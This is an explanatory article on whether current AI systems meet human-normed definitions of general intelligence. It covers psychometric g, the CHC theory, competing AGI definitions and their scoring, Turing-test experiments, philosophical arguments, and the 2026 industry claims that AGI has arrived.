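# Whether current AI systems meet human-normed definitions of general intelligence

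## What a human-normed definition of general intelligence is

General intelligence is competence across many kinds of mental task, rather than just one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that has it. Researchers have never agreed on how much competence this requires, or in which tasks. A human-normed definition lists several mental capacities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and requires a machine to do as well at them as a chosen kind of person. It bases the required level on how people perform, not on perfection or economic value. Some scholars think the AI systems of 2026 already meet such a definition, while others, using definitions that look much the same, think the systems fall well short.

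### General and narrow ability

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do nothing outside arithmetic. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat it as a prime example of narrow AI. They point out that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with a board in view of its camera. A person of no special talent would lose to the calculator at arithmetic and to Deep Blue at chess, but can add up a bill, learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, apologise for being late and walk to city hall.

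How well a system does a task is a different question from how many kinds of task it can do. Google DeepMind put the two on separate axes of a grid, with calculator software in the narrow column. ESSEC Metalab's *if her era has arrived what is next* reproduces the grid.

Breadth also comes in degrees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people cannot detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Hardly anyone concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Any definition has to specify which tasks matter, and a human-normed one specifies, roughly, the mental tasks that people can do.

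### How psychologists came to speak of general intelligence

In psychology, the term "general intelligence" comes from the study of differences between people. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman compared how the pupils of one preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and tone discrimination, the ability to tell two close tones apart. For each pair of rankings he calculated the correlation, a number that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when pupils who rank high in one tend to rank low in the other. All fifteen correlations were positive. The correlation between classics and French was 0.83. The lowest, between musical talent and tone discrimination, was 0.40, and musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63).

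Spearman's explanation was that all these activities draw, in different proportions, on one common function, which he provisionally called "General Intelligence". He estimated that the common function outweighed everything specific to the subject by 99 to 1 in classics, and that the two were about equal in music. He left open what the function was. He also noted that the best musician in the school was far from ranking high intellectually, an example of how individuals can depart from a general correlation.

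Psychologists have found the same pattern in test after test since then. They call it the positive manifold, and they call the common factor *g*. *g versus c* reports that low, zero and even negative correlations are frequent between single test questions, as opposed to whole tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one component, a single weighted sum of the test scores, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance between people. Moderate correlations are enough to produce that figure. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the largest component covers a share of (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*, so ten tests that correlate at 0.4 give 46 per cent.

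*g* may not correspond to anything in the head. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) contrast a thermometer reading, which a real temperature causes, with an economic index, which only summarises a complicated state of affairs. If *g* is like temperature, it is a real attribute that drives all the scores. But the correlations between test scores could also arise because any two tests share some basic mental processes, or because abilities help one another to grow in childhood, as language and thinking do. All three explanations may be partly right, and a century of research has produced no consensus on where *g* comes from.

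Krakauer is surprised, though not critical, that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to research on human intelligence, which already had a definition of it. In psychology, "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, whereas in the debate about AGI it usually describes how many abilities a system has and how good they are. A correlation describes a group of test-takers and doesn't set a level of ability that any one of them must reach. Krakauer analysed 19 language models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that one component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, far more than in people. He calls the data provisional because the sample is small, and he notes that newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, which inflates the figure. Even a larger sample would not establish whether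 the models are AGI, because a group of systems that were all weak, some slightly less so than others, could produce the same pattern.

What writers on AGI can more usefully take from psychology is an inventory of abilities. The best-known one is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built by statistical analysis of test scores. It has three layers:

- *g*, or general ability, at the top;
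- broad abilities in the middle, such as fluid reasoning (solving new problems without learned methods), working memory and visual processing;
- narrow abilities at the bottom, such as deduction or associative memory.

The list of abilities is not fully settled. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (2026) gives 17 broad ones. Even the top layer is in dispute. John Carroll put a general factor there, but John Horn thought it a statistical abstraction. In *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) recounts that the joint name, Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC), was a convenience that a test author brokered in 1999 while several people were working on overlapping test batteries. McGrew, who worked with both Carroll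 and Horn, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural. Critics have also objected that test authors designed major batteries to fit the theory and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew accepts the gist of this objection for the early years but considers it moot now that studies across other batteries have supported the structure.

### The three parts of a definition

A multi-capacity, human-normed definition needs a list of capacities, a reference human whose performance is the standard, and a rule for combining the separate scores into one verdict. Two groups have developed such definitions in detail.

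*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It derives ten components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognitive abilities, and McGrew, who helped develop that theory, is a co-author. Each component contributes up to 10 per cent to a total score. Only a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI, so a system cannot make up for a missing ability by excelling at others.

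In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten capacities, but their list is different. It includes attention, which is not a broad ability in CHC theory. *How do we measure attention?* describes attention in that theory as a property of many subsystems. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list, partly because it depends on hardware, and want testers to measure it separately. They compare machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Instead of a total score, they propose a profile showing the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms on each capacity. They do not specify the percentile at which AGI begins, but they write that a machine behind people in even one of the ten capacities cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

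An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a definition lists reasoning and memory, each with a test scored out of 100. A machine scores 90 for reasoning and 40 for memory. The median adult scores 60 on both tests, and an expert scores 80 on both.

| Capacities listed | Reference human | Aggregation rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, memory | Median adult | Average | 65 against 60 | Meets the bar |
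| Reasoning, memory | Median adult | Minimum on each | Memory: 40 against 60 | Falls short |
| Reasoning, memory | Expert | Average | 65 against 80 | Falls short |
| Reasoning only | Median adult | Minimum on each | 90 against 60 | Meets the bar |

The machine is the same in every row. Two people could agree on all its scores and still disagree about whether it has general intelligence.

The aggregation rule matters here because the machine's profile is uneven (many writers say "jagged"), very strong in one capacity and very weak in another. If it had scored 65 on both tests, it would have met the median adult's bar under either rule. Extreme unevenness is less common among people because their abilities are positively correlated, so someone who reasons very well is likely to have at least a passable memory. A machine's abilities are not guaranteed to be correlated in this way.

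### What these definitions leave out

Neither list includes consciousness. The closest item is Burnell and colleagues' "thought generation", the ability to produce internal thoughts that guide decisions, which they acknowledge may be difficult or impossible to evaluate. Otherwise they judge what a system accomplishes and stay neutral about how it does so.

Most versions also leave out bodily skill. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators. Four University of California scholars, whose *Nature* essay Erika Johnson describes for the university, cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and whose intelligence nobody doubted. But Burnell and colleagues include motor control in their detailed taxonomy, and Scientific American's *In the Race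 to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee.

A human-normed definition also doesn't require superhuman performance. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of everything well-educated people collectively know, since no single person has it. Superintelligence is a separate and much higher standard, and a machine could satisfy every human-normed definition discussed here without coming near it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the idea of superintelligence to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition requires a system to greatly exceed human performance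 in virtually all domains of interest.

### Turing's imitation game

The best-known attempt to compare a machine with people, a game proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), is older than the term AGI. Turing thought that settling "Can machines think?" by the common use of the words would reduce the question to an opinion poll, so he replaced it with the game. An interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. The test is human-normed because the man's rate of success is the standard for the machine. It has no list of capacities, because the interrogator may ask about almost anything. In one sample exchange, the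 player solves a chess problem after a fifteen-second pause. Because the answers are typed, the players' looks and strength don't affect the result. The interrogator's overall impression takes the place of a rule for aggregating scores, which makes the game easy to run, but a wrong guess does not reveal which abilities the machine has.

### What a current system consists of

An AI system tested in 2026 usually combines a large language model with tools and a harness. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes large language models as systems trained to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and work through problems. The tools might include a web search or a program that runs code, and the harness is the software that feeds the model its inputs, runs the tools and stores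 its notes. When the model outputs a search request, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

A test can score the model alone or the whole system, including its harness and tools, and the two scores may differ a good deal. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and because it is what people use. They concede that this awkwardly makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, its answers are evidence of how well it searches but little evidence of its memory. Burnell and colleagues argue that, at the very least, the people tested for the human baseline should have the same tools.

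### Five answers

There are five main answers to the question of whether current AI systems meet a human-normed bar. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose essay Johnson describes, say that current language models have general intelligence insofar as individual people do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current systems do not meet the bar yet, having scored GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, at 57 per cent. Burnell and colleagues hold that existing benchmarks cannot reliably settle the matter, and that people and machines must first take the same well-designed tests. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects test performance as evidence and argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system AGI would have to reproduce. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is a single bar to meet, arguing that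 any way of weighting so many different tasks into one scale is arbitrary.

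## The case that current systems already qualify

People claimed that language models had general intelligence well before the systems of 2026. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, tested an early version of GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology. They concluded in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that the model could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete AGI.

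Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further later that year. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compared the models of the time with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which gave it a generality that earlier machines lacked. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that the key step had already happened in AI, as it had in computing before faster and easier-to-use machines arrived. The comparison is inexact because computer science has a mathematical account of what makes a computer general-purpose, while mental ability has no agreed equivalent.

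Most researchers remained unconvinced that current systems qualify. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is only indirect evidence about whether a particular system qualifies, because the question asked for a forecast about a method, but respondents who doubted that scaling would produce AGI presumably didn't think it already had.

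### From "a human" to a bar

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument that current systems qualify. They argue for what the standard for general intelligence should be and interpret evidence that others had gathered, but report no new experiments.

Chen and colleagues start from the premise that people have general intelligence. They grant that one could coherently deny this, but set that view aside as too remote from the debate about AI. They also think Turing would have agreed with them. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is less sure about Turing, whose 1950 paper uses the word "intelligence" only once after the title. Their argument doesn't depend on Turing's agreement, only on the premise, which most of its critics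 accept.

A common informal definition says that a system has general intelligence if it "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", but it doesn't specify which human. If the system must match the best expert at each task, no person would qualify either. Marie Curie won Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry but was no expert in number theory. Requiring competence at everything is still too strict, since Einstein could not speak Mandarin. Chen and colleagues conclude that a definition that excludes nearly every person does not define general intelligence.

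For Chen and colleagues, general intelligence requires sufficient breadth and depth. Johnson explains breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth as strong performance within them. Chen and colleagues don't say how much is sufficient, because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Instead they rely on paradigm cases, which are clear enough to classify without a threshold, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

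They also name four things that general intelligence does not require:

- perfection, since even specialists have gaps in their own subjects;
- universality, since no individual can do every mental task, and nobody thinks less of people because an octopus can control eight arms independently;
- similarity to human beings, since the brain is only one possible design for a mind;
- superintelligence, since no person has it.

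Speed, efficiency and profitability are also irrelevant on this view. A company may reasonably want its software to be perfectly reliable, but a person doesn't have to be perfectly reliable to be considered intelligent.

The Curie and Einstein examples are a good argument against definitions that require expertise in everything, but not against those that require abilities almost everybody has, such as remembering last week's conversation or learning the way around a new office. A definition could require a minimum level of memory, perception and learning as well as reasoning, and still include nearly every healthy adult.

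Critics also complain that the definition shifts. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to insist on the tasks that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects to a slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because many readers see AGI as a milestone and attach expectations about jobs and scientific progress to it that go well beyond broad competence.

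### Three levels of evidence

Chen and colleagues do not think any single test is decisive, so they sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding levels. The Turing-test level consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level calls for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judge that the most capable models available had reached the first two levels by early 2026. They don't require the superhuman level for general intelligence, since few people reach it.

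Chen and colleagues argue from this evidence to general intelligence by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. People reason this way about one another all the time. A teacher who hears a pupil explain a proof, answer follow-up questions and then solve a fresh problem concludes that the pupil understands the proof. The teacher does not look inside the pupil's head, and no single answer is decisive, but together the answers support the conclusion. Chen and colleagues want machines to be judged the same way, and they point out that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than there is for the models.

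The inference from performance to general intelligence is strongest when the tasks are varied and unfamiliar, because a rival explanation has to cover all of them. Memorised answers might explain a good exam result, and special-purpose design might explain an olympiad medal, as it explained Deep Blue's chess. Neither would explain how one system could do well in the olympiad, write working code and advise somebody on a difficult letter to a landlord. This range is a strong argument against calling these systems narrow AI.

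Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who replied at Daily Nous, accepts this kind of inference but thinks it has to take account of everything we know, including how a system came about. A glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop. It would no longer be enough if we learnt that a lot of people had spent a lot of time making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelves. Maudlin thinks we are in that position with AI, since large teams of engineers built the systems. (He goes further and argues, from the thought experiment of an enormous lookup table, that behaviour alone could never be enough.)

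Even someone who judges intelligence by behaviour has reason to want more behavioural evidence from a machine than from a person. People's abilities are correlated, so a person who can solve PhD-level physics problems can almost certainly follow a film or remember what you told them this morning, and nobody needs to test for it. Chen and colleagues can't simply assume the same of a machine, because they deny that general intelligence has to resemble the human kind. Leon Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that language models learned about the world through processes unlike human learning, and that nobody has a detailed account of how their abilities emerged.

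### The Turing-test experiment

The evidence for the lowest level includes a controlled version of Turing's imitation game. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for paid research. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, though they work at the same university.)

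In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with two "witnesses" on a split screen. One was a person and the other an AI system, and both tried to pass as human. After five minutes, the interrogator decided which witness was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Each participant took part in eight rounds. The software delayed the systems' messages to imitate the time a person would take to read, think and type. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

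Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with two kinds of prompt. In the basic prompt, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it recent news and the rules of the game. In the persona prompt, they also gave it a character to play. For the Prolific workers, this was a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, usually answers in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. They chose this prompt because it had done best in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models.

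They included two weaker systems for comparison: GPT-4o with the basic prompt, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators weren't guessing at random, which would have given every system a score of about 50 per cent and made it seem to pass. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators judged the system to be the human.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
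|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both groups. Interrogators picked it over a real person almost three times in four. This was a big advance on a simpler test by the same researchers, in which each interrogator talked to only one partner. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that interrogators in that test judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real people 67 per cent.

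It is less clear what the result shows about intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, but asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when the reason they gave was that a witness didn't know something. The persona prompt exploited this by instructing the model not to claim wide knowledge of the world. GPT-4.5's success rate doubled, from 36 to 73 per cent, when it followed instructions to write less and appear to know less, though these instructions can hardly have doubled its intelligence.

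Jones and Bergen accept part of this. They describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, and say that any evidence it gives about intelligence should be considered alongside other kinds. They don't accept that the model won by superficial tricks alone, since in every game it had to seem more human than an actual person. They also think that a model is flexible partly because a prompt can easily change its behaviour. Both points are fair, and the experiment does show that a model can hold an adequate short conversation, which is all that Chen and colleagues' lowest level requires. But a five-minute chat doesn't test whether a system can learn a new skill or remember anything the next day.

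Patrick Lin, another philosopher at Daily Nous, suspected after a quick look that the whole argument depends on behaviourism and the Turing test. He is more accurate about behaviour than about the test, because the expert-level evidence would still stand without Jones and Bergen's experiment.

### Parrots, world models and words

Chen and colleagues also answer a series of objections. Some depend on whether general intelligence requires a body, agency or a sense of self. Three others are about abilities that general intelligence plainly needs and the models allegedly lack, so evidence of performance is directly relevant to them.

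Chen and colleagues argue that current models can solve new, unpublished mathematics problems. This would count against the "stochastic parrot" objection that language models merely recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them, since such models should fail on truly new problems. Critics might then demand discoveries on the scale of relativity, a standard very few people have met.

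A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objects that models only interpolate, filling in between examples they have seen, and do not extrapolate beyond them, but concedes that most of what people do, including most science, is interpolation too. Another commenter doubts that the distinction is useful. If each example has only one feature, such as height, it is easy to see whether a new case falls between the old ones. With thousands of features, a new case will almost always fall outside the old ones in some respect, so practically everything a model does with new material counts as extrapolation.

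In February 2026, a reader at Leiter Reports asked whether AI models find new mathematical techniques or apply known ones to similar problems. Another reader pointed to AI-assisted solutions of a few problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and placed them somewhere in between, leaning towards known techniques. By September, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI was reporting a score of 97.6 per cent for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The claim that models must fail on new problems has not held up. How far they can depart from known methods is a separate question, and most human mathematicians would also do poorly by that standard.

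The second alleged deficiency is the lack of a world model, an internal representation of how the physical world works. Chen and colleagues reply that to have one, a system need only be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. If someone drops a glass on a tiled floor, a system that can say what would have happened to a pillow has, to that extent, a world model. Current language models answer such questions easily.

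Some critics want more than correct answers. They also require a systematic representation inside the model that produces those answers, and a commenter at Leiter Reports cites research on both sides of that question. For a definition that judges performance, correct answers seem to be enough, since people's understanding of the physical world also shows in what they predict and do. But a few good answers about falling objects don't establish whether a model is right as often as people are. That requires testing both on the same questions about many kinds of physical situations.

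The third objection is that language models understand only words, because they learned from text. Chen and colleagues reply that developers now train frontier models on images as well. They add that language contains much of what people know about the world, and models can apply this knowledge to tasks that are not mainly linguistic, such as suggesting which experiment to run next.

Models that can process images may still interpret them poorly. One commenter at Leiter Reports describes a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked several models to draw a possum and label five parts of its body. The drawings were fine, but the models placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. Another commenter thought this was probably an engineering problem, because developers had typically attached the vision components to models they had already trained on text. That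 commenter expected a solution within one to three years.

A legal example in the same discussion is harder to dismiss as an engineering problem. One commenter says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter thinks this is because the models learn from written judgments, while the reasons that actually decide a case, especially on appeal, often go unwritten. If that is right, training on pictures would not help much, because they don't contain the missing knowledge either.

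### No score for any capacity

The largest gap in the argument is that Chen and colleagues do not score any capacity separately. They name some domains and compare the models with individual people, but they give no rule for combining results across domains. Their evidence consists of achievements, which usually draw on several capacities at once. Winning an olympiad medal, for example, requires reasoning and a store of mathematical knowledge, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the system can form new memories.

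The machine in the earlier example scored 90 for reasoning and 40 for memory. A list of its best achievements would mostly reflect its reasoning, and might look much the same if its memory score were 10.

One reply to this, in the spirit of their argument, is that people with severe memory disorders are still intelligent. David Duffy, at Daily Nous, compares the failings of language models with neurological deficits, including the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, and doubts that any of them rules out general intelligence. The reply is good if the definition is built on paradigm cases. It is weaker if the definition requires a minimum in every capacity, because a person with a profound memory disorder would also fail to meet it, however intelligent we would ordinarily call them.

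It is also unclear which system is supposed to qualify. Chen and colleagues write about current language models in general, but GPT-4.5 achieved the Turing-test result with a particular prompt, and other models earned the olympiad medals. The Curie example depends on judging people one at a time. Nobody faults her for lacking skills that other scientists had, and by the same standard, a model shouldn't get credit for what other models can do. AGI Society applies this rule to GPT-6 Astra. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof survives scrutiny, it will be strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

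### The announcements of September 2026

The most widely publicised claims that AGI has arrived came with much less argument. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on the model as the moment AGI was created. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he added (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*). He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

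Brockman had been vaguer before the launch, when he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. The company's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which is an economic bar rather than a human-normed one in the sense used here.

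A few days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second such announcement of the year. In the first, in March, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. On an earnings call in August, he dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks, which is an odd qualification for a term that refers to general intelligence.

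Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Brockman was launching a product. Huang noted when he praised Astra that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more would soon be in use. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, including $89 billion from data centres, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (*Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*). The two companies also depend on each other. Brockman told Stratechery that Nvidia was OpenAI's preferred partner for computing and that "we need Nvidia".

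Brockman's opinion might still be well founded, since he had presumably used Astra more than almost anyone outside the company. But neither man gave other people a way to check his claim. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, examined both statements on 10 September and found that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Chen and colleagues don't give an exact threshold either, but they say what they mean by general intelligence and why they think the evidence is enough, so critics can dispute each step.

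AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. It found no generally accepted test, and it found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For Turing's imitation game, its table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models.

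## The case that current systems fall short on a scored battery

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues score each ability separately. In October 2025 they published a battery of tasks covering ten abilities, applied it to two OpenAI models, and found that both fell well short of a well-educated adult. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the claims made for language models.

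"A Definition of AGI" judges a system by how many kinds of mental task it can do (its versatility) and how well it does them (its proficiency). It takes the details from psychology because people are the only existing example of general intelligence.

### The ten components

The table gives one sample task for each of the ten components, which count equally.

| Component | Sample task |
|---|---|
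| General knowledge | Say whether it takes longer to make a sandwich or bake a loaf |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document of several pages |
| Mathematics | Work out the chance that a ten-seat plane is overbooked, if seven passengers are certain to come and five others each have an even chance |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps knows that they are mouldy |
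| Working memory | After watching a video of a kitchen, say where the stove is for somebody facing the window |
| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a 3,000-word story read two days ago |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that won't fold into a given cube |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme |
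| Speed | Close all the tabs in a browser, one by one, with a virtual mouse |

Working memory is what a system can hold while it works on a task, and long-term storage is what it keeps afterwards. To separate the two, testers must ask the storage questions in a new session, with external tools switched off. In most of the examples, the system has 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience before it gets those questions. Retrieval covers how readily the system produces ideas from knowledge it already has, and whether it makes things up when that knowledge runs out.

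The battery has no separate component for social skill. Hendrycks and colleagues count empathy as part of common sense, reading facial expressions as part of vision, and keeping track of what someone else knows as part of reasoning.

### How a system earns marks

Each component breaks down into narrower abilities, most worth a few points. For science, a system earns a point for each subject in which it would get the top grade in the American Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school pupils take for university credit. Two subjects out of physics, chemistry and biology are enough for full marks, because this part is meant to test for appreciable knowledge of science, not of every subject.

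Hendrycks and colleagues test induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. They wrote or collected two private sets, which a developer is unlikely to have trained on. A system gets no points if it scores below the human median, one if it reaches the median, and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. The puzzles are given once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions, so induction is worth four points in all.

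Other marks are all or nothing. A system gets two points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests whether it can read a clock face. It gets either four points or none for avoiding hallucination. A system can therefore improve a good deal without its score changing.

The standard also varies from item to item. For speed, it is the average well-educated adult, and any time the system spends "thinking" counts against it. Full marks for induction require performance at the 90th percentile. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total of 100 per cent describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a degree. They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. One current-affairs question, for example, is who the president of the United States is.

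Hendrycks and colleagues' definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset of questions. A model may do well on a fixed set of questions without being able to do the task, especially if its developer trained it on similar ones. They name existing benchmarks to make some of the tasks concrete, but usually treat a good benchmark result as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend rephrasing the questions to see whether the model still gets them right. If someone builds a better test of, say, planning, testers can use it without changing the definition.

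Because of this flexibility, a score depends partly on who marks it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different totals, and they call their own figures estimates. They take human levels for several items from earlier research, but they don't report giving the whole battery to any group of people.

### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Scores are percentages of the total, so 10 is full marks for a component.

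| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None lost |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None lost |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; adapting to rules that change without warning |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of the auditory items, most of the visual ones |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
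| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding hallucination; two of six kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | All visual reasoning and scanning; some perception and generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgment; part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Some versions of the paper give GPT-5 a score of 58 per cent because of a one-point difference in working memory. The summary table in the December 2025 revision gives 5 for working memory, but the detailed scores beneath it still add up to 4, as in the table here.

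GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with more than half of the gain in reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. It did not improve in long-term storage, retrieval or speed. The three memory components accounted for 22 of the 43 points it still lacked.

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' training data. Developers train the models on enormous amounts of text containing facts, well-formed sentences and worked mathematics, so they do well on tests where that helps. Training does much less for what the paper calls "foundational cognitive machinery", and long-term storage is the clearest example. A language model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) normally stay fixed while people use it, so what a user tells it in one session is lost by the next unless another part of the system has saved it. One would therefore predict a score of roughly zero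 on long-term storage tests given in a new session without external tools.

To earn the four points for hallucination, a system must hallucinate on fewer than 5 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, without searching the internet. One of the paper's own examples asks for the context in which Winston Churchill gave his famous inaugural address of 1961, a speech that was actually John F. Kennedy's. A good answer corrects the mistake instead of inventing a plausible setting for Churchill. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero because neither met the 5 per cent threshold, so their equal scores don't show that they hallucinated equally often.

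### Substitutes for memory

People who use these systems for long projects have found ways around the missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. They think this makes the system look more general than it is.

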